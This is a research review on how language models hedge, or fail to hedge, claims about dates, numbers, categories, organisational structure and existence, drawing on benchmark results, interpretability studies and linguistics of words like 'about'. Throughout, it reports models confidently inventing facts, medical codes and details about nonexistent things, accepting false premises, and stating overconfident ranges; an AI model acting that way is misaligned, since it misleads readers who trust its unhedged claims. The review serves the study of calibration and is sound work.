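FactNet and HalluEntity also count errors differently. FactNet counts each fact once, but in HalluEntity a wrong date can add two wrong number words, and each correct repetition of the subject's name lowers the error rate for names. ChatGPT could also choose which facts to include in a biography and leave out a birth date, whereas GPT-4o had to answer the questions it was given.

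Position in the sentence may account for some of the rest. In HalluEntity, 9% of the first six words of a sentence were wrong, compared with 25% of those in the middle and 36% of the last six. English sentences usually begin with something the reader already knows and put the new detail later, and in a biography the new detail is often a year. The published rates don't separate the effect of being a number from the effect of coming last. The position effect would also apply to a claim about who reports to whom, as in "its laboratories have reported to the inspections division", where the part most at risk of being wrong is at the end.

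Common nouns were wrong 33.6% of the time, nearly as often as numbers. Many claims about categories and structure depend on a common noun, such as "lawyer" or "agency", so these claims may also be error-prone. The evidence is only suggestive, because the rate also covers common nouns that have nothing to do with categories, but it doesn't support the idea that only the numbers in a biography are risky.

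Yeh and colleagues also tested whether word probabilities could identify the errors. They had 17 open models score ChatGPT's text. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, word probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.57, little better than chance. The best method reached 0.78 by focusing on keywords and counting uncertainty about earlier words towards the scores of later ones. Word probability alone flagged too much correct text at the start of sentences and missed more errors towards the end, where most of them were. Because other models scored the text, the result doesn't measure ChatGPT's own confidence, but it does suggest how a false ending can seem likely once the beginning of the sentence is in place.

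A third dataset comes from real conversations. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) checked 800 exchanges between people and 25 models from April to August 2023. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the exchanges overall, but in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers and 60% of those about dates, times and calendars. These figures are grouped by the topic of the conversation rather than the type of claim. One of the errors is a muddled solution to a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, which is a failure of arithmetic. Remembering when an agency was founded is a different task, so the 60% can't be used as the error rate for that.

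The ranking of claim types also varies between models. The birth-date and business-founder data from Chen and colleagues showed this for calibration, and *PhantomBench* (2026) shows it for error rates. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B differ on whether questions about dates or about existence cause fewer hallucinations. An error rate from GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to whether another model's hedges are justified.

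### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Sadi and colleagues counted hedges, which FactNet and HalluEntity do not record. In May 2026 they told models to answer "accurately and concisely", without mentioning confidence, so any hedges were unprompted. Overall, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, with a range from 60.8% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic wording such as "definitely". Most of the others were plain statements or close to it, but most correct answers were plain statements too.

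Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. But hedges were too rare to separate wrong answers from right ones well, and the wording predicted error with an AUROC of only 0.56. In about 70% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, either both answers have a hedge or neither does, so a reader who looks only for hedges has to guess which is wrong.

The half of the experiment that used incomplete questions bears on existence claims. For example, Sadi and colleagues reduced a question about the tribe of the Apache leader Geronimo to "Of which tribe was this chief?". To answer, a model had to assume that the question meant a particular chief. The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered most of the others, getting 52.0% of those answers wrong. Only 5.7% of the answers stated such an assumption or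 pointed out that something was missing. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be chance. The Velmark answer similarly assumes that there was a merger. Since the models rarely flagged missing information, they may not flag a doubtful merger either, though the experiment did not test this.

Sadi and colleagues have released their prompts, answers and labels, so anyone could sort the 142 questions by type of answer and compare how often the models hedged on each. The comparison would be imprecise, because their percentages imply only about 200 hedged answers in total. If those were spread evenly across five answer types, there would be about 40 for each type, or eight for each type within a single model.

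Someone would also have to recheck the answers for approximators, which the original coding could have missed. Hedges can be hard to code consistently. When two raters first scored the same answers for verbal uncertainty, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They reread the definitions, scored the answers again and reached 1.0.

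### Answer types in SimpleQA

The best existing material for a larger comparison comes from two tests of factual recall. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have one indisputable answer. ChatGPT classified 32.8% of the answers as dates, 24.1% as people, 15.3% as numbers and 9.9% as places. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions, corrected some of the answers and balanced the types. The research group Epoch AI's page about its own runs of the test, also titled *SimpleQA Verified*, gives the new shares as 22% dates, 20% people, 19% numbers, 15% places and 25% other.

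Despite these labels, neither paper breaks its results down by answer type, but both report how often each model failed to commit to an answer. The rate ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4o mini to 75.3% for Claude 3 Haiku in the original paper, and from 0.7% for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 to 66.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the 2025 paper.

Haas and colleagues call this figure "Hedged", in a narrower sense than usual. It covers only responses that the grader judged not to settle on one answer, so "I think it was 1974" doesn't count. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that a grader applies the label "not attempted" to free text afterwards, rather than the model selecting it as an option.

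The models differ far more in how often they answer than in how accurate their answers are. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were right on 55.9% and 54.1% of the questions they attempted, but Gemini attempted 98.9% of them and Claude only 35.5%. The newest models still differ in how often they answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined to choose 1.1% of the time and ChatGPT Astra 68.6%. Half of the questions had no right option, so declining was often correct, but Astra also declined 63.0% of the questions that did have one. Because models vary this much, it would be rash to generalize about how language models hedge dates from one or two of them.

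Changing the prompt can have an even larger effect. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions without instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models in a short note that "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Such a note could therefore outweigh any difference in how often models decline questions about dates and places.

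Anyone could calculate the missing error rates by answer type for recent models by combining Epoch's logs with the dataset. The logs contain each question with the model's answer and grade, and the dataset lists the answer type. The models almost never refused to answer in these runs, so refusals would barely affect the comparison. Epoch's retired runs, which did not tell models to guess, could show which types the models declined to answer most often.

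But the way researchers chose the questions would distort those error rates. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. To balance the types, Haas and colleagues then removed the easier questions from the larger groups. Dates had been the largest group, and their share fell by a third, so they probably lost more easy questions than numbers or places did. Questions about dates would then look harder than they are in ordinary use.

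Wei and colleagues also excluded facts that change over time, which rules out current headcounts. The labels include no category, structure or existence claims. The breakdown could show whether models treat dates and numbers differently from people and places, but it would not test the "four divisions" half of the hypothesis.

### Whether hedged numbers are uncertain enough

A hedged claim can still be overconfident. Suppose readers take "roughly 3,000 employees" to mean between 2,700 and 3,300. If the true headcount falls outside the implied range for half of such claims, "roughly" is too weak a hedge. Nobody appears to have measured how often the truth falls within the range that such words suggest, but there are results for models that give explicit ranges.

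*LLMs are Overconfident* introduces FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from a school science competition. A typical question is "How many pennies would it take to cover the state of Pennsylvania?" The answer is about 10 trillion. The researchers asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges that should contain the answer with a given probability, and scored them on 500 questions. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time.

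The ranges also barely changed with the confidence level requested. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. When the researchers instead built ranges from the probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers, those ranges contained the answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time. The model's internal probabilities therefore reflected considerably more uncertainty than its stated ranges did. The researchers hypothesize that a model behaves as if it draws on only some of the possible values each time and leaves out the extremes, which would fit the similar results across confidence levels.

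Solving these puzzles about orders of magnitude is a different task from recalling an agency's headcount. But if models are this poor at widening a range when asked, there is little reason to assume that "roughly" reflects the right amount of doubt.

Michael and colleagues varied the accepted margin directly in a test called LifeEval. They gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and minimum age, and asked each model to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare it with the probability each model stated.

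| Accepted margin | Average stated confidence | Actual probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 24.6 points too high |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | 11.5 points too low |

The models lowered their confidence as the margin shrank, but not nearly enough. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and find it in people too. It can arise without any wish to seem sure, because confidence that follows accuracy only loosely falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones.

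All LifeEval questions ask for the same type of claim, an age, yet the models went from underconfident to overconfident as the margin tightened. A model could therefore be overconfident about "four divisions" just because the claim is exact, and it might be just as overconfident about "exactly 2,987 employees". The precision required also varies in SimpleQA Verified, where graders require an exact match for counts up to 50 but allow errors of about 1% or 5% on larger numbers.

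The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Michael and colleagues measured how many points overconfidence rose for each point of difficulty. A model whose confidence never changed would score about 1. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.996, and the six ordinary chat models averaged 0.732. The five reasoning models averaged 0.168, with DeepSeek-R1 as low as 0.053. Expected calibration error averaged 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Results from older chat models, including FermiEval's, may therefore overstate how badly current models judge numerical uncertainty, at least when they have time to reason.

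The LifeEval figures are based on the confidence models stated, not on the wording of their answers. In 54 cases across the study, a model used wording such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". The researchers reasonably excluded these answers because they had no rule for scoring them, so this large study of confidence leaves out the hedged wording discussed here.

Tests of 2026 models have not yet filled this gap. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after working out an answer. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence beforehand was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.500), but its confidence afterwards reached 0.791. This difference could matter for words like "roughly", which English puts before the number. A model that writes without planning has to choose the hedge before it has produced the figure, which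 may make it harder to hedge correctly when the number has to be calculated. The improvement on factual recall was modest, which suggests that waiting would help less with a remembered figure, such as a headcount.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports results for dates and times separately. One model had an expected calibration error of 0.045 across all its Portuguese test items, but 0.312 on the group about dates and times. This shows that a good average can hide poor calibration on one type of item. It is weaker evidence about how chatbots state founding years, because the tested models make decisions of fixed types rather than state facts.

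### The three claims

The claim that models hedge quantities and dates more than category, structure and existence remains untested. FactNet's refusal rates were almost identical across its four types, so they show no extra caution about numbers. But GPT-4o refused so few questions that a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Refusal rates also don't capture the usual way to hedge a number, which is to write "about".

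Indirect evidence supports the claim that models hedge structural claims less than their error rate warrants. GPT-4o was wrong on 31.7% of relations and refused 2.5% of them, and the models that Sadi and colleagues tested gave most of their wrong answers without a hedge. Unless structural claims are an exception, models also state most of their wrong structural claims without a hedge. The same evidence implies that models hedge too few of their dates, so the shortage of hedges may have little to do with structure.

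Whether a difference in hedging would be miscalibration depends on which numbers are compared with which other claims. On FactNet's figures, dates and relations are equally unreliable, so a model should not hedge dates much more than relations. Quantities are more reliable than relations, so it should not hedge them more either. But it would be right to hedge dates more than places, because GPT-4o got dates wrong almost three times as often. None of these studies gives an error rate for categories or organisational structure, so the comparison can't yet be made for the Velmark sentence.

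## Confident claims about existence, category and organisation

Some facts are harder to recall than others, which makes it difficult to compare a model's caution across types of claim. *PhantomBench* avoids this problem by asking only about things that don't exist. Any date or definition a model gives is wrong, so it has equal reason to hold back on both.

### Questions about invented things

The researchers made up names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept 62,411 names that had no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing exists, what it is or means, where it happened or originated, and when. A judge model counted a response as a hallucination if it treated the thing as real without expressing enough doubt. The table shows how often this happened, averaged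 over 17 categories of name.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | Where? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 13.8% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 20.8% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 23.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 83.5% | 76.7% |

Every model was more likely to explain what an invented thing was than to give a date for it. The difference was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave explanations nearly ten times as often as dates. Gemma 3 12B usually answered as if the thing were real unless it was asked whether the thing existed.

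The researchers also tested more models on a smaller sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 events, works and places. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash explained 41.6% of the invented terms but dated only 14.1%. Across 12 models, one tested at two levels of reasoning effort, explanations were more common than dates in 23 of 26 comparisons. In one of the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash dated 37.8% of the invented events, works and places and explained 31.7%.

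This comes closest to testing the hypothesis directly, at least for dates. "What is it?" usually calls for a category claim, such as "it is a film festival", so the results suggest that models are more likely to say what kind of thing something is than when it began. They are weaker evidence about hedging, because the score records whether a model answered as if the invented thing existed, not how it worded the answer. For example, "I'm not sure this exists" would count as an abstention, but "around 1974" would probably count as a hallucination, just like "1974".

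The gap also has a fairly innocent explanation, which is that a name can reveal what kind of thing it refers to. Someone who had never heard of the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival could guess that it was a film festival, but not when it began. Models hallucinated more on an extra set of questions, which asked where a term's name came from, what the term was used for and how it related to other terms, than on dates and places. The researchers suggest this may be for a similar reason, because a wider range of answers would sound plausible.

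Comparing dates with places partly avoids this difficulty because both need a short, specific answer. In the smaller sample, models gave places more often than dates in 25 of the 26 comparisons. Some of the invented names contain a place, such as Melbourne, which would make the place easier to guess. But the pattern also holds in 12 of the 13 comparisons on abstract terms, whose names rarely contain one. The wording of the questions may still contribute, because one question is where a term is "commonly used", which a model could answer with "in medicine".

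Llama's 1.4% should also be read with some caution. Llama abstains relatively often on real things, so it may simply be reluctant to answer. A model can also abstain while still implying that an invented thing exists, for example by replying that the thing has no particular release date. The researchers count such replies as abstentions, though they were more common with familiar real things than with invented ones.

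A model that expresses doubt about one thing may still make false claims about something related. A close reading of 64 abstentions found that 23 included specific claims about something related, and 11 of those contained false information. In another case, Qwen 3 8B replied that an invented "Delta Air train crash" did not appear to be well documented, then described a 2017 incident in which a train derailment near Atlanta's airport grounded a Delta plane.

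### How existence claims slip in

Gemini 3.6 Flash treated an invented term as real only 6.3% of the time when asked whether it existed, far less often than when asked to explain it. The question "What does entermolecule chemistry mean?" presupposes that the phrase means something. A model that answers accepts the presupposition without writing "entermolecule chemistry exists", so the answer has no sentence about existence to hedge.

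*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from 2023 and 2024 accept false presuppositions. Each of the 1,500 prompts was about a "famous meeting" between two historical figures whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. GPT-4 rejected nearly all of the prompts, while Mistral 7B accepted the premise in 68%. The researchers searched training text for three of the models and rarely found both names from a pair in the same document, so these models were probably not repeating someone else's mistake.

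GPT-4 did much worse when the false presupposition was a number. Another 1,084 prompts asked for more items than exist, such as "List 2 continents that contain the letter 'v'". The instructions allowed GPT-4 to answer "no response", but it still produced a list 39% of the time, and on average 65% of the items on those lists were wrong. It also answered 48% of requests for references supporting false claims. On average, about a third of the titles it listed were missing from Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers.

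GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but the false counts show how a user's question can introduce a structural error. Suppose someone asks for the names of the Velmark authority's four divisions when it has only three. To list four, the model has to invent one. The answer would then be wrong about both which divisions exist and how the authority is organised, although the user supplied the number.

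A task can also carry a presupposition. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 match phrases in hospital discharge notes to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. Writing down a code implies that the catalogue contains it. When the models worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of all the codes they wrote did not exist in the current US edition. The share was higher among distinct codes, between 19% and 55%, because the models invented many different codes and used most of them only a few times.

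Many of these codes could never have been valid, because the last digit of a SNOMED code is a checksum calculated from the other digits, and the models often got it wrong. At least half of the 100 phrases that drew the most invented codes had a real code in the answer key, so the models weren't inventing codes only where the catalogue lacked a real one. When the models could choose from a list of retrieved candidates, GPT-5.2 invented no codes and the two Claude models invented one each. Looking things up can therefore nearly eliminate false claims about existence, although the models then missed about three-quarters of the phrases they should have coded.

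A medical code is written in digits but names a concept, so under the hypothesis it counts as an existence claim rather than a quantity. Putting "roughly" in front of it would make no sense. The output format also did not allow hedges such as "I think".

### Category claims

The codes that did exist provide some evidence about categories, because each one assigns a phrase to a kind of disorder, finding or procedure. When Born and colleagues marked the phrases for the models, GPT-5.2's real codes were right 34.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 48.1% and Claude Opus 4.6's 52.4%. So models' category claims can be wrong about half the time or more, at least when the models have to choose among thousands of narrow categories. The figures depend heavily on the answer key, much of which came from software that the researchers' own company sells. The researchers acknowledge that this favours their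 system in the comparison.

"Regulatory agency" is a much broader category than most medical codes. The models invented codes slightly more often for specific concepts than for general ones, with a correlation of 0.09 between specificity and invention. Similarly, "public body" would be a safer description of the Velmark authority than "regulatory agency", and the exact legal form would be riskier than either. A model can therefore be cautious about a category by choosing a broader one, just as it can write "the 1970s" instead of "1974", and counting hedge words would miss this.

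Some errors in a classification can be detected without an answer key. If a model gives a genus of birds more species than the family that contains it, at least one figure must be wrong. The same check works for an agency, which can't have fewer employees than one of its divisions. These checks compare quantities, so they test whether the model's account of a classification is consistent, not whether the model is overconfident about which family a bird belongs to. A direct test would ask the model to name the family and state its confidence, and would include groups that taxonomists have recently moved.

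### Structural claims

There is even less evidence about structure. No published test appears to compare how confident models sound with how often they are wrong when they describe organisation charts, software architecture, legal structures or document outlines. Three benchmarks from 2026 cover related tasks, but they mostly measure errors rather than how confidently the answers are worded.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026) has AI agents sort scattered records into hierarchies and compares the results with the hierarchies in the original sources. Across 45 systems, most errors were above the lowest level. In one set of tasks, the records never named the groups that owned the design proposals, and agents kept the proposals intact but filed them under the wrong group. In another set, half the outputs left out a whole layer. An agent that made such errors about the Velmark authority might identify every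 office correctly but put some of them under the wrong division.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reproduced the complete hierarchy in at most two of 50 tasks in each of two task families. A complete match is a strict standard. If a chart has 30 reporting lines and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get the whole chart right only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Scores that gave credit for individual relations ranged from 40.8 to 77.9 out of 100, so the agents got a good deal of the structure right.

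*FirmCORe* (2026) tests whether models can spot opportunities for two companies to work together and describe the relation between them. The models were better at recognising an opportunity than at working out its structure. On the Chinese version of the test, 17 models made 18,392 relevant decisions, and in 27.7% of them they recognised a real opportunity but got its direction wrong. This is like knowing that the laboratories and the inspections division are connected but reversing who reports to whom. The rate is close to the 31.7% of relations that GPT-4o got wrong in FactNet, though the tasks have little else in common. In some of the errors, the models favoured the most common direction, as they would if they were guessing from a typical structure.

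*ENTLORE* (2026) comes closest to measuring expressions of doubt about an organisation. Its hardest questions are about facts that no company document states outright, so the model has to infer them. The study gave models the relevant pages and told them not to assert anything missing from those pages. Models said the fact was missing in only 19.5% of their completely wrong answers to these questions. The instruction conflicted with the task, because the pages did not state the right answer either, but that should have made models say this more often.

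Eight of these questions asked how many people worked on a project. Even with the relevant pages, the models got only one right in 64 attempts. The sample is small and one question was ambiguous, but the result complicates the contrast between quantities and structure. A model has to establish who belongs to a project before it can count them, so a wrong answer like "about 12 people" may come from a mistake about who is on the team.

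### Recognising a name

Research on models' internal computation offers a partial explanation for these confident errors. Models represent whether they recognise a name, and this affects whether they answer.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many components, few of which are active at once and many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In all four categories, some components were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones. For example, one responded to LeBron James and another to an invented player called Wilson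 Brown.

The researchers then altered these components while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered questions. With the "unknown" component strengthened, the model refused nearly all questions about unfamiliar names and even one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, when it normally declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

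*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* summarises a related mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses by default, and recognising a name suppresses the refusal. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a review of the Anthropic paper with the same title, the name of the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the facts needed to answer the question.

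A model can recognise a name without reliably knowing facts about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Their internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly before they had written a word, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 at every size. But under a strict standard, the smallest model described none of 42 famous athletes correctly every time, and the largest did so for only 19. The smaller models mostly failed by identifying the athlete correctly but adding false achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

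Brzezinka also counted hedges. Of the models' 2,520 one-sentence answers to "Who is X?" about famous, obscure and invented athletes, only two were refusals and one was hedged. Most answers to that question assume the person exists and state a category, so the models made such claims with almost no sign of doubt. However, the models were small, and Brzezinka did not ask a matching question about a number. Responses vary more in larger panels of models. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models often refused to describe people they did not recognise, while others always produced a confident-looking biography.

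A general sense of familiarity with a subject is also too coarse to determine which claims a model should hedge. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a simple predictor on older models' internal representations of a name. Its predictions correlated at 0.58 to 0.68 with the share of questions about that name that the model answered correctly, and they were lower for names on which the model hedged more often. But the predictor can't identify which facts the model lacks. It might estimate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, without indicating that the model doesn't know which military academy he attended.

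Name recognition could explain why the model confidently states a false reporting line for the Velmark authority, but not why it hedges the headcount in the same answer. If its caution depended only on how familiar the name was, it would hedge both equally. In PhantomBench, models also responded differently to different questions about the same invented name. The type of claim must therefore also affect how cautious a model is, whether because some answers are easier to guess or because of how people write about dates.

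### Which claims readers check

An unhedged error does less harm if the reader checks it anyway. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to read long answers from Qwen3-8B and highlight anything that seemed doubtful. Participants often doubted exact dates, numbers, names and titles, and some expected models to make up precise details. They usually looked these details up on the web, partly because that was quick. They were more likely to ask the chatbot to explain a statement if it was vague or needed background. They rarely checked a longer passage claim by claim.

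These readers distinguished specific details from general statements, rather than numbers from words. They might well look up the name of a division or the date of a merger, but they would have much less reason to suspect a phrase like "is a regulatory agency". Some also noticed contradictions, such as an object first detected in 1968 that people had supposedly observed in 1054. Readers therefore have some chance of catching a structural error that contradicts another sentence, but they don't have that clue when a reporting line is wrong yet consistent with the rest of the text.

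Mei and colleagues then built a tool that marks doubtful details and relations and explains what might be wrong with them. They compared it with simple confidence labels on each sentence in a study of 18 people, who could check five claims per answer. Thirteen said the tool pointed out details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. One described how a sentence about somebody's legal work contained several separate questions, including the structural question "Was it one firm or several?", which is easy to overlook. The participants were all between 18 and 26 and the study did not compare types of claim, so it can't establish how often readers miss structural errors.

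Even if two kinds of claim are wrong equally often, the kind that readers check less could mislead them more often. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of headcounts and 30% of reporting lines are wrong, and that readers check 60% of the headcounts but only 10% of the reporting lines. If every check finds the error, readers will believe a wrong headcount 12% of the time and a wrong reporting line 27% of the time. A wrong reporting line may also do more harm, since someone who wants to challenge a laboratory result could write to the wrong director.

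Hedging only the numbers might make this worse. Six participants worried that the tool's markings interrupted their reading or narrowed their attention, and one said of an unmarked sentence that might contain an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". If readers treat "roughly" as a similar marker, they will check the headcount but not the reporting line.

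## What training text teaches about numbers and about structure

A language model may hedge numbers more than structure because it imitates human writing, which has many short ways to hedge a number, such as "roughly", but few to hedge a claim about how an organisation is structured. The model's own uncertainty may also take a different form for each. Its guesses about headcount may spread over many nearby values, while its guesses about the number of divisions may cluster on one plausible value. Researchers have tested parts of these hypotheses, but apparently not separately for each type of claim.

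### Loosening a number

English has many words and phrases for approximating numbers. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021), which describes software for calculating with uncertain quantities, lists twelve of them with a range that each might stand for. "Almost" covers a narrow band just below the number, "over" an equally narrow band just above it, and "around" a band five times as wide as "about". A figure "on the order of" 3,000 could be anything from 1,500 to 15,000. These ranges are suggestions for programmers rather than measurements of how people use the words, but they illustrate how much a writer can convey about a number with a word or two.

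Round numbers can be read as approximate even without a hedge word, and larger ones seem to allow more imprecision. *Rounding and magnitude* gives the example of "there were 200 people at the meeting", which most people would accept if the exact count were 197 or 204. An analysis of every number in two large collections of English text found that round numbers are especially common among larger numbers.

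Claims about structure have no hedge as short as the "about" in "about 3,000 employees". Nobody writes that the laboratories report to "roughly the inspections division", because divisions don't lie on a scale where one is close to another. An unsure writer can make the claim vaguer ("the laboratories are on the technical side") or add a phrase such as "I think". But "I think" draws attention to the writer, and the editor of an encyclopedia or an annual report would probably cut it. If so, training text from such sources will often include "about 3,000 employees" and rarely include "I think it has four divisions".

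Someone who describes an authority's structure may also have good reason to be sure, such as working there or looking at its organisation chart. The model learns the confident phrasing from many such descriptions and can then use it for an organisation whose chart was not in its training text.

### When "around 40" is more informative than a range

People use approximators to inform listeners as well as to protect themselves from error. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2021) argues that "around" can give a listener information that no exact range would. In its example, a guest who didn't count the 77 people at a party is certain that there were between 40 and 100, thinks 70 is the most likely number, and gives the range from 60 to 80 an 80% chance.

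"Between 40 and 100" would be safe, but it wouldn't show which numbers the guest finds likely. "Between 60 and 80" would be more informative, but it would be false if 85 people had come. Adding "with 80% confidence" would be accurate but clumsy. "Around 70" gives the guest's best guess without ruling out 55 or 85.

The account of how a listener interprets the word is fairly simple. "Around 40" means that the number lies within some distance of 40, but the listener doesn't know the distance. Suppose attendance comes in tens from 0 to 80, and the distance is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. An attendance of 40 fits all five distances, 30 and 50 fit four of them, and 0 and 80 fit only one. If the listener had no earlier expectations, each number's probability is proportional to how many distances it fits. That makes the probability 5/25, or 0.20, for 40 and 4/25, or 0.16, for 30. The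 general rule is:

> P(k, after hearing "around n") ∝ P(k) × P(distance ≥ |n − k|)

P(k) is the probability the listener assigned to k before hearing the sentence. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) apply the rule to a speaker who has ruled out attendances of 0 and 80 and thinks 40 is by far the most likely.

| Attendance | Speaker's probability | Listener's, after "around 40" | Listener's, after "between 10 and 70" |
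|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64% | 20% | 14% |
| 30 and 50, each | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| 20 and 60, each | 1% | 12% | 14% |
| 10 and 70, each | 1% | 8% | 14% |
| 0 and 80, each | 0% | 4% | 0% |

They compare the two messages by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the listener's probabilities end up from the speaker's:

> Divergence = sum over all k of speaker(k) × ln(speaker(k) / listener(k))

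The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. It is 0.65 after "around 40" and 0.89 after "between 10 and 70", mostly because "around" gives more weight to 40. Any narrower range excludes a number that the speaker considers possible, which makes the divergence infinite. Any wider range is less informative. So no "between" message gives a divergence as low as "around 40" does.

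This result depends on the infinite penalty, which assumes that the listener takes a range completely literally. "Between 30 and 50" covers 96% of the speaker's probability. If a more relaxed listener left a 4% chance for the numbers outside that range, the divergence would be about 0.24, much lower than for "around 40". The paper presents its case as proof that a vague word can be the best choice, not that it always is. It also leaves out messages that state probabilities, because these are cumbersome.

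The original paper uses the same probabilities for whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the arithmetic would favour "around four divisions" just as much. If people rarely write that, it may be because anyone who knows an organisation well enough to describe it can count its divisions. But "around" can't apply to a reporting line, because there is no numerical distance between the inspections division and the licensing division. A speaker who is 64% sure that the laboratories report to inspections has to use a shield such as "probably".

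A model that imitates people may also pick up hedges that don't express doubt. Égré and colleagues mention a speaker who has exactly 29 students, knows it, and still says "around 30". A reader can't tell from the text alone whether its author was unsure or just rounding. Even when the author was unsure, the hedge reflected the author's uncertainty, which may be quite different from the model's.

### Hedges in collections of human text

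If imitation explains the pattern, human writers should hedge numbers more often than structure. *A fact-aligned corpus of numerical expressions* (Williams and Power, 2010) describes the best material for testing the numerical half. The corpus contains newspaper articles and scientific papers that repeat the same numerical facts many times, with labels on hedges such as "about" and "a little under". Because the fact stays the same, a researcher can see how often writers hedge it without worrying that some facts are harder than others. But the corpus has no matching set of structural claims.

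Other work counts numbers or hedges, but doesn't compare types of claim. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus to find out what affects how often people use them. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) reports that 17% of sentences in a set of biomedical papers and 23% in a set of Wikipedia articles express uncertainty. Uncertainty is therefore common in the kind of text that models train on, but these percentages don't show whether it concerns numbers, categories or something else.

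*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* gives a partial list of five hedges, four of which ("many", "often", "sometimes" and "approximately") concern amount or frequency. This is only a slight hint that people mostly hedge quantities, because the list doesn't show how often each hedge is used. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of hedges beside numbers with hedges beside statements of category or structure. Such a comparison wouldn't need a language model, and a few thousand labelled sentences from encyclopedia articles about organisations would be a good start.

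Approximators such as "about" can also make a speaker seem less competent. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 371 people rated speakers who gave exact or approximate numbers. In one scenario, a speaker tells an insurance agent or a friend that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". People rated precise speakers as more competent, knowledgeable, well prepared and helpful, but also as more pedantic. The difference in competence ratings was larger when the situation required precision, as with the insurance agent.

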